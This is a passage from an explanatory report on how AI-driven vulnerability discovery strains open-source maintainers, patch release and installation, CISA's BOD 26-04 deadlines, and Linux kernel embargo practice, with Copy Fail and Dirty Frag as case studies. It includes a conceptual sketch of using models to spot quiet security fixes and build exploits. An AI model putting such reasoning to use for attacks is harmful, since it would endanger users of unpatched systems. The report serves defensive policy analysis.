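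Stenberg suspected that people were sending these reports for the money, since curl offered up to $10,000 for a critical flaw. The bounty had paid out over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws since 2019, but the project closed it on 1 February 2026.

Then the reports improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how, by April, slop had stopped being a problem and 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty and how much from better models. In an informal poll, contributors to more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Firefox, said they were seeing the same trends.

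The maintainers' workload did not fall as reports improved. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. About 15% were real vulnerabilities, which meant about one a week, roughly ten times as many as in mid-2025. The other reports still needed attention, and many described ordinary bugs. In one batch of 45 AI-found reports, Stenberg (2026) counted five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports of things that weren't bugs, and one that was completely wrong.

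A convincing report can take longer to assess than an obviously bad one. In an October slide deck, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess. If the average were six hours and one report arrived every day, assessment alone would take 42 hours a week. Stenberg also cites an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan.

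Stenberg was already working more than 50 hours a week, and curl's maintainers eventually stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers recovered and caught up on other work, and several other projects took similar breaks. Stenberg didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. A researcher who found a flaw on 1 July had to wait a month before curl would look at it, and measures of fix time that start with the report would not include that wait.

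Until the autumn, every curl vulnerability of the previous few years had been of low or medium severity, so long waits for fixes probably did less harm than the number of open reports suggests. In late September or early October, the team received a report of a high-severity flaw and brought its next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October. The release was also to fix 21 less serious flaws. The previous record for a single release was 18 vulnerabilities, set earlier in the year, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026).

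Some projects still receive invalid reports. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that in a Linux Foundation survey, large projects suffered most from slop and their maintainers ranked burnout as their main concern. Finders can reduce this problem by checking more of their findings before reporting them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Maintainers then have much less to read, but the finder has the backlog, as Anthropic does with its unreviewed candidates.

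### Can AI write the fixes?

Models can often draft a fix. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven autonomous systems searched more than 54 million lines of code. By Atkinson's account, they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real flaws, and they patched 11 of the real ones. The average cost was about $152 per completed task.

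Atkinson uses the 11 out of 18 (61%) to argue that AI is better at finding flaws than at fixing them. But that rate is far higher than the 12% of reported flaws with a patch on Anthropic's dashboard. The comparison is loose, since the flaws differ and 18 is a small number, but it suggests that drafting the repair isn't what delays most fixes. Atkinson notes that after a model produces a patch, engineers still have to validate it, test that it doesn't break anything else, coordinate disclosure and schedule a release.

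Curl's experience is consistent with this. Stenberg notes in his slides that reports rarely contain fixes, but that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Suppose a team spends six hours assessing each report and two hours writing each fix, and one report in six is a real vulnerability. Six reports then take 38 hours, and a perfect patch for the real vulnerability would save only two hours. If outside reviewers had filtered out false reports beforehand, all six reports the team received would need fixes. They would take 48 hours, and supplied patches could save up to 12. Candidate patches therefore save more time when someone has checked the reports first.

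Maintainers also have to check the patch. The completely wrong report in curl's batch of 45 described safe code as dangerous and recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Even a correct patch can leave related flaws in the surrounding code, as the React2Shell patch did.

*Issues found*, a public tally from the security company Trail of Bits, lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases, of which 1,357 were confirmed. Trail of Bits supplied many of the fixes itself. Projects had merged 466 fixes, and another 213 were awaiting approval. The merged fixes amount to 23% of the reports, nearly double the share on Anthropic's dashboard. This is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Many of the findings come from a few projects, and a merged fix may not yet be in a release.

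Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, its policy for reports from January 2027, promises a candidate patch when the company's tools have produced one. The patch is to be labeled with its origin, and Anthropic offers to help the maintainer finish it. To show how much time this saves, Anthropic would have to publish fix times for similar flaws reported with and without a patch.

Even an immediate, correct patch can't reach users before the next release. Curl 8.22.0 came out 70 days after the previous version. If fixes are finished at random times during a cycle of that length, they wait an average of 35 days for the release, more than a third of a 90-day embargo. A project can shorten this wait by releasing more often, but that means more work for its maintainers and more updates for everyone downstream.

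## How long users take to install a fix

The patch gap is the period when attackers can study a fix that users haven't yet installed. The first part runs from the public source change to the release that includes it. The second runs from that release until users have installed the update and restarted whatever was running the old code. *The Chromium Chronicle #32* (Ressler, 2023), written for Chrome's developers, uses "patch gap" only for the first part, which is the part developers can shorten.

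In the image-library example, the maintainer published the source change and the release together, so the hospital's whole 55-day gap came after the release.

### Firefox, Windows and company networks

In Anthropic's Firefox test, the median wait between a source change and its release was 19 days. Mozilla's move to roughly weekly minor updates should shorten that wait. A finished fix waits an average of three and a half days for a weekly release, compared with about 15 days for a monthly one, though testing adds to both.

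Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so for Windows the whole patch gap comes after release. Its Autopatch service manages updates for organisations. According to Xiao and colleagues, Autopatch typically takes seven days to get a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11, a schedule they consider fast. Until a device restarts, it may still be running the old code. For the most urgent flaws, Microsoft can release a patch outside its monthly schedule or issue a "hotpatch", which needs no restart.

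Most organisations take much longer, even with flaws they know attackers are using. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reports that the data come from more than 13,000 organisations and that the 43 days run from detection of the flaw. If both figures cover the same flaws, the median must exclude those that organisations never fully fixed, so the typical wait is longer than 43 days.

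The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, but its own figure from them is much lower than Verizon's. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives Qualys' median time from detection to repair as nine days, unchanged from earlier years. The figures probably differ because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, as an "instance", while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when the organisation has patched it everywhere. Suppose a company has a flaw on 100 servers, patches 60 within nine days and finishes the last on day 43. The median repair time is at most nine days, but an attacker could still get in on day 42.

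| Data | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox fixes | Public source change | Release | Median 19 days |
| Windows Autopatch | Release | Patch reaches 90% of devices | 7 days |
| Windows Autopatch | Release | Forced restart | 11 days |
| KEVs, counted per machine | CISA listing | Machine patched | 65% by day 28 |
| KEVs, counted per organisation | Detection | Every affected machine patched | Median 43 days |

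### Are organisations getting slower?

Organisations appear to be patching more than before but have even more to patch, based on Qualys' figures. In 2025, 35% of KEV instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. The total number of instances grew by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, so the backlog at day 28 more than doubled, from about 80 million to 184 million. Organisations also patched 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024, but these made up a smaller share of the total.

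runZero's *Beyond bugs* quotes a suggestion from Verizon's full report that patching may have a "speed of light". At their best, organisations fix only 30% to 40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection. Abbasi, whose company sells tools for automating this work, takes the suggestion as an argument for automation.

The data suggest that organisations are limited more by how many fixes they can handle than by how quickly they can install each one. In the first of the four years Qualys studied, 31 million of 68.7 million instances, or 45%, were still open at day 28. That share fell to 27% by 2024 and rose again only when the workload jumped. Autopatch also shows that an organisation can patch most of its machines within a week if the process is automatic, although Autopatch has an easier task than a company that must update products from dozens of vendors.

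Verizon's data end in November 2025, before most of the growth in flaws found by AI, so the backlog may have grown since. But the work of installing fixes grows more slowly than the number of flaws, because one update can fix many of them. For example, administrators did not have to install a separate patch for each flaw fixed in Microsoft's record October release.

### What holds an update back

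*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) divides patching into six stages. The vendor first triages the report, which means checking it, ranking it and assigning it to a developer. It then writes the patch and tests it. Some updates also need a partner's approval before release. For example, a mobile network may have to accept a phone update. The last two stages are delivery to users' devices and activation, which may require a restart.

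In an emergency, vendors can usually speed up triage and writing the fix, and their agreements with partners tend to allow exceptions. Testing and delivery are harder to speed up because a badly tested update can destroy users' data or "brick" a device, so that it no longer works and can't even receive a corrected update. Vendors therefore often release an update to a few users first so they can stop if something goes wrong, but this delays protection for everyone else.

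How much a vendor can safely rush a patch depends on the product. If an update breaks a mobile app, users can install the next version from an app store, and their data is usually safe on a server. A bricked phone has to go back to the shop or the manufacturer. Silvanovich adds that users who lose functions after a security update are less likely to install the next one, so a rushed patch can also delay the installation of later ones.

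Many devices check for updates at fixed intervals. If they check once a day, some will receive an emergency fix almost a day late. Vendors can push updates instead, but this generally requires more infrastructure. Users also postpone updates that need their attention, especially those that require a restart.

These obstacles are more severe for industrial control systems, medical devices and embedded devices such as internet-connected cameras. Xiao and colleagues say this is because owners can often update these devices only during fixed maintenance windows, only the manufacturer can change the firmware (the software built into the device), and some devices have to run without interruption.

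The hospital in the earlier example might also own a scanner that contains the flawed image library. Hospital staff can't replace the library themselves, so the manufacturer has to build and test new firmware, and the hospital then has to take the scanner out of use to install it. If the hospital installs updates every three months, firmware released at a random time waits about 45 days on average. The hospital also has reason to be careful, because a failed update could disable the scanner and delay patients' examinations.

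### What faster installation saves

An organisation with 1,000 machines might install an update at a steady rate on 900 of them by day seven, then use a forced restart to install it on the other 100 on day 11. This example assumes that attackers have an exploit on day one, which is reasonable given how quickly Mythos Preview built its exploits. Each machine adds one "machine-day" of exposure for each day it remains open to the exploit.

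About 871 machines still lack the update on day one, and 100 still lack it on day seven. An average of about 486 machines are exposed over those six days, for a total of 2,914 machine-days. The last 100 machines remain exposed until day 11, which adds 400 machine-days and brings the total to 3,314.

| Installation | Machine-days of exposure | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 900 machines by day 7, the rest on day 11 | 3,314 | – |
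| All machines by day 7, with the last 100 on that day | 2,914 | 400 |
| 900 machines by day 3, the rest on day 11 | 1,600 | 1,714 |
| 900 machines by day 3, the rest on day 5 | 1,000 | 2,314 |

If attackers had needed 30 days to build the exploit, as they often did before AI, the exposure would have been zero in every row, and an organisation that took 11 days to update would have gained little by hurrying. When the exploit is ready on day one, that organisation can cut its exposure by more than two thirds if it finishes on day five instead.

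A longer embargo does not by itself reduce this exposure. If the finder and the vendor keep the flaw secret for 90 days instead of 30, the fix and the exploit that attackers derive from it both come 60 days later, and the organisation still has 3,314 machine-days of exposure. If an attacker independently finds the flaw at the start of those extra 60 days, the delay adds 60,000 machine-days, because none of the 1,000 machines has a fix. The extra time can reduce exposure after release only if someone uses it to prepare, for example by building and testing the packages that users will install.

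The table understates the importance of the slowest machines. If the last 100 never get the update, they add 100 machine-days of exposure every day, and by day 37 more than half of the total has come after day seven. This is a realistic concern, since 9% of the KEV instances in Qualys' data for 2025 were in a "long tail" that remained open.

Machine-days are a crude measure because they treat all machines and all flaws alike. A server that anyone on the internet can reach is at more risk than an office computer behind a firewall, and nobody ever writes an exploit for many flaws. An organisation that can't update everything in three days therefore has to decide which machines to update first and how to protect the others in the meantime.

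### Switching off the vulnerable part

A vendor can sometimes make a flaw unreachable before it has a fix ready. One method is a feature flag, a condition in the program that the vendor can change from a remote server. Vendors mostly use these flags to test new features on some of their users, but they can also use them to turn off a dangerous feature. Apple did this in 2019, when a flaw in Group FaceTime let callers eavesdrop on people. Silvanovich reports that several vendors can also turn off individual codecs, the components that decode audio and video, and have calls use another codec.

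The vendor can test the program with the flag on and off long before an emergency, and changing the flag means sending users very little data. This avoids much of the delay in testing and delivery. However, the vendor must have put the flag in the right place before anyone found the flaw. Users may also lose a feature until the real fix arrives, and a device that can't contact the server stays vulnerable.

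Meta has built a more elaborate system. Its engineers compiled two versions of WebRTC, a library for video calls, into the same program and used a flag to choose between them. They can release a new version with less testing, because they can quickly return users to the old one if something breaks. If the new version contains a security fix, though, returning to the old one may bring the flaw back. Silvanovich suggests combining two different libraries that do the same job. A flaw in one would then be less likely to affect the other, but the vendor would have to test both.

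People who run vulnerable software, or carry its traffic, can also take temporary measures. The hospital could stop accepting image files from outside until it had updated the library. For React2Shell, Cloudflare used its web application firewall, which inspects requests on their way to customers' websites and blocks those that look like attacks. *WAF Release* (2025) shows that Cloudflare deployed its blocking rule on 2 December, a day before React released the fix. The rule's description didn't name React until 3 December, so it gave attackers little help in finding the flaw. A rule like this gives site owners more time to update, but it blocks only attacks that match it and pass through the firewall.

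Three days later, further work on the same protection caused an outage. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were gradually rolling out a change that let the firewall inspect requests of up to one megabyte, instead of 128 kilobytes, when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off through a different system, which applied the change to every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes, until the engineers reversed the change.

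Cloudflare had used its emergency switch many times, but never on this type of rule. The case supports Silvanovich's advice to test emergency measures in advance, and it shows that the test has to include the specific setting engineers will change. It is not a good argument for waiting, because the gradual rollout of the larger limit did not cause the failure. A supporting change did, and the engineers could have introduced it just as gradually.

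### CISA's three-day limit

CISA's Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, sets rules for which updates US federal agencies must install first. One reason CISA (2026) gave was that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) binds civilian agencies in the federal executive branch, but excludes national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Contractors have to comply only if their contracts require it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, but agencies must review those contracts. The directive doesn't bind private hospitals, although CISA encourages every organisation to adopt its rules.

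The previous directive gave agencies 14 days to fix any newer flaw in the KEV catalogue and six months for older ones, regardless of which machine had the flaw. Under BOD 26-04, the deadline depends on whether people outside the agency's network can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker gains total or only partial control. CISA publishes the last three factors for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out which of its machines people outside its network can reach.

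The three-day limit also covers some flaws that don't meet all four conditions, according to the fuller accounts in Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) and Netzer's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Some summaries, including the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), describe the limit as applying when a flaw meets all four.

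| Machine exposed | Flaw in KEV catalogue | Attack automatable | Control gained | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |

The last row follows Tenable because Netzer's table appears to contain a misprint there. The two also disagree about the time limit for a listed flaw that gives total control of an internal machine through an attack that can't be automated. Tenable puts it at three days and Netzer at 14 days.

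Agencies have 14 or 60 days to fix other flaws, and can leave those with the lowest risk until the machine's next major upgrade. When CISA tried the system at one large agency, only 1% of flaw instances fell into the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. If other agencies have similar proportions, the directive could reduce their total workload even though its shortest limit is much stricter than before. The deadlines also depend on the circumstances. For example, an agency may get more time if it disconnects a machine from the internet, which gives agencies a reason to protect machines temporarily.

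The check for intruders, which CISA calls "forensic triage", is necessary because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who has already got in. CISA advises agencies to identify the affected systems within two hours of a flaw's listing and to collect evidence before patching, since a computer's memory is erased when the computer loses power. They should patch within 24 hours and report their findings within 72.

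Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, or attacks that begin before CISA lists the flaw. The second problem is common, since VulnCheck usually had evidence of exploitation before CISA did. The last row of the table partly addresses this, because its three-day limit applies to some of the most dangerous flaws even if no one has reported an attack. If the hospital's flaw had been of this kind and the hospital had followed the same rule, counting from the day the distribution shipped the package, it would have updated by 11 May, 18 days before the first attack, instead of 20 days after it.

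No compliance record exists yet for the new time limits, because agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt them. The previous KEV directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed deadlines, as SecurityWeek notes. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, describes an inspector general's report on a separate directive, which set a deadline of June 2025 for securing cloud services. Of 102 agencies, 88 had not adopted all the required settings by the deadline, and 78 still hadn't in February 2026. The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to enforce its directives. The cloud directive is only partly comparable, because it concerned settings instead of patches, and an agency that missed a single setting counted as a failure.

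CISA may also have trouble finding out which agencies comply. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) explains that CISA's dashboard relies on agencies to update it, and that many agencies had blocked the internet addresses CISA scans from. The new directive requires agencies to stop blocking those addresses and to automate their reports.

CISA has already set very short deadlines in individual cases. On Tuesday 27 October, it gave federal agencies until that Thursday to deal with PHP flaws that attackers were exploiting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). PHP's developers had patched two flaws on 21 October. If these were the same flaws, an agency that waited for CISA's order could have met the deadline and still been exposed for eight days after the patch.

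## Embargoes shared among many parties

Users can get a fix sooner if the people who build their packages learn of the flaw during the embargo. In the image-library example, the distribution shipped its package two weeks after the maintainer released the fix. If the maintainer had sent the finished fix to the distribution in confidence on 10 April, the distribution could have prepared its package during the embargo, and both could have published on 24 April.

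Large open-source projects often share embargoes among many parties. Jeremy Stanley, who works on security fixes for the cloud software OpenStack, explains that distributions add a fix to their own copies of the code, adapting it to older versions where necessary ("backporting"), so that their packages are ready when the security advisory appears. The project's next official release may come days or weeks later.

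Many more organizations depend on the Linux kernel than on an image library. Distributions package it, cloud providers run their customers' programs on it, and makers of routers and medical scanners build it into firmware. All of them need time to prepare, but anyone who knows about a flaw can leak it. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a flaw during an embargo, the chance of a leak would be about 5% with five recipients and 19% with 21.

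### Two mailing lists with different clocks

Reports of Linux kernel flaws go to the maintainers of the affected code and to the kernel security team, a small group of developers with a private mailing list. Distributions receive warnings through a separate private list, linux-distros, run by the security project Openwall. A May 2025 copy of its membership lists 21 distributions.

The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* documentation counts the embargo from when a robust fix is ready. The kernel security team prefers to release the fix immediately, but the reporter or an affected party can ask for a delay of up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The only valid reason for a delay is the time needed for testing and coordinating a large rollout.

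On the linux-distros mailing list, the embargo period starts with the first message, whether or not anyone has written a fix. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days, describes less than seven as preferable, and gives one day as a reasonable minimum.

Suppose a researcher reports a kernel flaw to both the kernel security list and linux-distros on 1 June, and the developers finish the fix on 21 June. The linux-distros rules require the flaw to be made public by 15 June, six days before the fix is ready, while the kernel's normal limit allows it to stay secret until 28 June. The kernel team therefore tells reporters not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

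The 14-day maximum still applied in March 2026, when list members slightly exceeded it. Openwall's log shows an embargo of 14.15 days for several flaws in AppArmor, which restricts what programs on Linux can do. The parties planned to publish on 3 March, then on 10 March, but published on 12 March because they were waiting for the patches to appear in the main kernel source.

In 2026, the Linux kernel removed the embargo for flaws found with AI. On 6 May, Linus Torvalds proposed a rule that "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public". Willy Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied with some reservations that this "would definitely help us a lot". Tarreau wrote the new documentation, which Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* describes as part of Linux 7.1. Anyone who uses AI to find a kernel bug must now treat the bug as public, but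 should keep the code that triggers it private and give it to maintainers on request.

### Fixing a flaw quietly in public

Kernel developers also have an older way of protecting users: fixing the flaw in public without calling attention to it. A developer posts the patch on an open mailing list as an ordinary bug fix, and a maintainer merges it. An attacker then has to spot it among thousands of other changes.

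Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, writes in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (Greg KH, 2026) that the security team checks the report, brings in the right developer and gets the fix into Torvalds's source tree as soon as possible. The team's role ends there, and it makes no announcements to anyone.

Concealment is one reason for working in public. The kernel documentation also argues that a small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and can't test as widely.

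This custom conflicts with private coordination. Distributors that maintain older kernels need to know which of the thousands of changes are urgent, and the kernel team won't tell them. Unless the reporter warns them, they find out when the details become public, at the same time as attackers. But if the reporter does warn them, the reporter and the distributors may be keeping a secret about a fix that is already public.

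Openwall normally considers a flaw public once its fix is in an open repository. It has made exceptions for some kernel flaws, and for curl flaws of low or medium severity, where the change doesn't look like a security fix. These exceptions protect users only until an outsider recognises what the change fixes. In spring 2026, two kernel flaws showed the weaknesses of both practices within nine days.

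### Copy Fail

Copy Fail let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found the flaw with the help of Xint Code, the company's AI scanner. The Decoder reports that the scan took an hour and that a 732-byte script could exploit the flaw on nearly every distribution released since 2017. The kernel team received the report on 23 March, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* dates the discovery to April.

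Kernel developers merged a fix, and Theori published the flaw on 29 April, 37 days after the report. AlmaLinux is a member of linux-distros, but it built its patched kernels only on the day of publication, so it evidently got no head start from the 37 days. It released the kernels to all its users on the evening of 1 May, before Red Hat, whose distribution it normally follows (AlmaLinux, 2026).

Users on the public mailing list asked why the kernel team had not singled out such a serious flaw. Kroah-Hartman answered that nothing had made it stand out from hundreds or thousands of other reports until its finders released their exploit. He could not remember whether the original report had included an exploit.

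Borecraft (2026) reports that CISA added Copy Fail to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue on 1 May, citing evidence of active exploitation, and that Microsoft had seen preliminary testing by attackers. AlmaLinux moved quickly, but its fix reached users the same day as CISA's warning.

### Dirty Frag

Copy Fail prompted Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, to look for similar flaws. Kim found two, together known as Dirty Frag. One was in ESP, part of the kernel's support for encrypted network connections, and the other was in RxRPC, which supports a distributed file system. Each could be exploited on some systems where the other could not, so an attacker who had both could take over machines running any major Linux distribution.

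| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29–30 April | Kim reports both flaws privately to the kernel team and posts patches on a public kernel mailing list |
| 4 May | Kuan-Ting Chen writes a different patch for the ESP flaw |
| 5 May | A maintainer applies Chen's patch to a public source tree |
| 7 May | Kim gives linux-distros the details and an exploit, under an embargo until 12 May |
| 7 May, hours later | An outsider publishes an exploit for the ESP flaw, and Kim publishes everything |
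| 8 May | The ESP fix reaches the stable kernel releases, and Microsoft reports possible attacks |
| 10 May | The RxRPC fix enters the main kernel source |

Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) confirms that Kim sent the patches to the public list at the end of April. Hex Rabbit's *xfrm* (2026), which gives Chen's side of the exchange with the maintainer, shows that the ESP fix was in a public tree by 5 May. When the five-day embargo began, the fix had therefore been public for two days and Kim's own patches for about a week.

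The outsider was a researcher who uses the name SiCk. The Decoder reports that third parties broke the embargo after independently discovering the same class of flaw, and other accounts left open the possibility of a leak. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, denies both. Brad Spengler, a kernel security specialist, had publicly called the ESP fix "copyfail-class". SiCk worked out the flaw by reading the change and built an exploit, without any contact with linux-distros or knowledge of the embargo.

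This is SiCk's own account, and it covers only one of the exploits then circulating, but the dates support it. Kim had waited for the maintainers to accept the ESP fix before telling the distributions, as the kernel rules recommend. Kernel developers normally review and accept patches in the open, so following that advice meant starting the embargo after the evidence was already public.

The agreement with linux-distros allowed early publication if someone else released an exploit. Hyunwoo Kim published *Dirty Frag* at the request of the list's members and included instructions for administrators on disabling the vulnerable parts of the kernel. Kim wrote that no patch existed for any distribution. This was true of finished packages, but AlmaLinux (2026) used the public ESP fix to build test kernels the same day, before Red Hat had any patches.

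The next day, the Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 7.0.5* (2026) listed the ESP fix, but Greg KH (2026) confirmed in *Dirty Frag* that no released kernel yet fixed the RxRPC flaw. The early publication also meant that Dirty Frag had no CVE number at first. Tok (2026), in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*, warned that organisations whose tools track flaws by CVE number would initially miss it.

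The evidence of attacks is weaker than some reports suggest. Microsoft described "limited in-the-wild activity" that might involve either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, while The Decoder reported that Microsoft had confirmed active exploitation within 24 hours. In the case Microsoft described, the attackers had already logged in to the machine remotely before they took full control. The Decoder also attributes attacks using Copy Fail to Iranian groups, but Microsoft named no group or country in its post, so the attribution should be treated as unconfirmed.

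In a message forwarded by Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, Kim concluded that the ESP fix of 5 May had accidentally opened another flaw, "fragnesia", which stayed open for about nine days. Schaumann (2026), under the same title, pointed out that the people who found fragnesia listed every version affected by Dirty Frag as vulnerable, which would make the flaw older than the fix. If Kim is right, public review of the patch missed a serious side effect, and the distributions quickest to ship it also spread the new flaw soonest.

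### How AI weakens both customs

AI helped find Copy Fail, but SiCk describes reading the ESP fix and mentions no AI tool. Dirty Frag therefore shows that a quiet fix gave little protection against skilled people already looking for that type of flaw. AI could let many more people find flaws by reading fixes, and look for every type of flaw at once.

Suppose a project merges 1,400 changes a week, 20 of which repair exploitable flaws. A model reads them all, correctly flags 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the others. An attacker now has 87 changes to examine instead of 1,400, and 18 of them repair exploitable flaws. The attacker can ask a model to build an exploit for each of the 87 and discard those that fail. Merging a fix without announcing it therefore hides it much less effectively, even though about four out of five of the model's flags are wrong.

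There is little evidence so far that attackers do this on a large scale. The autonomous system that GTIG found waited for vendors to announce their patches, and the probes that followed the cohttp fix may have been a coincidence. Distributions could run the same kind of search to find urgent fixes that nobody has told them about, but they would still have to build and test their packages after the fix was public. At best, they would start at the same time as the attackers.

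Rediscovery is a greater threat to private coordination when the embargo is longer. Under the constant-rate formula, if half of all flaws were found again within 90 days, a second party would have about a 4% chance of finding a given flaw within five days and a 10% chance within 14 days. Even at that very high rate, most short embargoes would end before a second party found the flaw. The risk is greater for flaws that many people find on the same day using the same tools, a pattern the kernel team reports.

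Some maintainers have concluded that even a short embargo isn't worth the trouble. In April, Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. In a message that Bagnall quotes, Alan Coopersmith lists the Linux kernel and the makers of three DNS servers, BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, as seeming to agree. (DNS servers translate website names into network addresses.)

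Dropping the embargo saves the maintainers work, but distributions then can't start preparing their updates until the day of publication. If nobody else has found the flaw, publication also gives attackers information they did not have.

### What could replace the old arrangement

Each proposed remedy protects some users by making others wait.

| Remedy | Would it have prevented SiCk's exploit? | Who loses out |
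|---|---|---|
| Embargoes of a few days | No, the exploit came within hours | Anyone who needs weeks to prepare an update |
| Private development and simultaneous release | Probably, because there would have been no public fix to read | Outside reviewers, and users whose suppliers are not in the group |
| Continuous releases | No, but some users could have updated before it appeared | Users of older or rarely updated versions |
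| A smaller notification list | No, the list did not leak | Suppliers removed from the list, and their users |

AlmaLinux's response to Copy Fail suggests how short an embargo could be. AlmaLinux finished its kernels about two days after publication, so three days' notice might have let it release them at publication. But it relied on volunteers from its user community to test the kernels, which it could not have done in secret. A manufacturer that needs weeks to test a scanner's firmware would gain almost nothing from three days' notice.

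Short embargoes are also spreading outside the kernel. CPANSec (2026), which handles security for the public library of modules for the programming language Perl, decided in April to cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14. It argues that users need to know about a flaw in time to protect themselves, even if the module's author has not fixed it. Some module authors objected. Many of these modules depend on a single volunteer, and if that person is away for two weeks, users will get a public warning with no fix.

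Private development would most directly address what went wrong in Dirty Frag. Developers would write and review the fix in a closed repository, then publish the source code, packages and advisory together. This could still fail if someone outside the group found the flaw, as Chen may have done with the ESP flaw. It is unclear whether Chen discovered it independently or started from Kim's public patch. Kernel developers would also lose the wide review they value, and even public reviewers can easily miss something, as they did with fragnesia.

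Continuous releases avoid the need for secrecy by getting each fix to users as soon as it is ready. The ESP fix reached the stable kernel three days after it entered a public source tree, and a faster release could have shortened that gap. Continuous releases work well for people who run the latest kernel and update automatically. But distributions that support the same kernel for years still have to backport the fix, and the hospital still has to wait for new firmware for its scanner.

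A smaller list lowers the chance of a leak, but the linux-distros mailing list is already selective. To join, a distribution needs a one-year record of releasing security fixes within ten days of publication, users outside its own organisation, and someone trusted to vouch for it. Distributions that only repackage another distribution normally can't join. These conditions are sensible, because a slow distribution would make poor use of early warning, but they exclude most device makers and any company that maintains Linux only for itself.

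A large cloud company can't use its distribution team's membership to protect its whole cloud early. Amazon's Linux team is on the list, but the rules forbid it to tell the rest of Amazon or its customers about an embargoed flaw. Members also may not ship a fix before the agreed date, even without explaining it. In rare extreme cases, they may quietly protect the infrastructure most essential to their users' security.

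For open-source projects that can manage it, developing the fix privately and then giving distributions a few days' notice looks like the best combination for the most serious flaws. It gives the people preparing updates a head start and leaves little time for others to rediscover the flaw. But it takes too much effort to use for every flaw, and the kernel receives far too many reports to handle them all this way.

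### Red Hat's case for trust

Red Hat, which sells one of the most widely used Linux distributions to companies, defends coordination between people who know and trust each other. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI "cannot trump the need for a human- (and trust-) driven process".

Red Hat's policy relies more on trust than on contracts, and it does not require a non-disclosure agreement. Red Hat keeps an embargoed report confidential until a date it has agreed with the other parties. It prefers embargoes shorter than 30 days but tries to keep the date realistic. Once a flaw is public, Red Hat discloses it whether or not a fix exists.

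The way linux-distros divides its work supports Fox's position. Red Hat is mainly responsible for proposing and sharing fixes, while Ubuntu takes the lead in reviewing patches and checking for related flaws. Although AI can help write and test patches, each company still has to rely on its competitors not to release before the agreed date. A member that leaks information must tell the reporter and the list immediately and investigate what happened.

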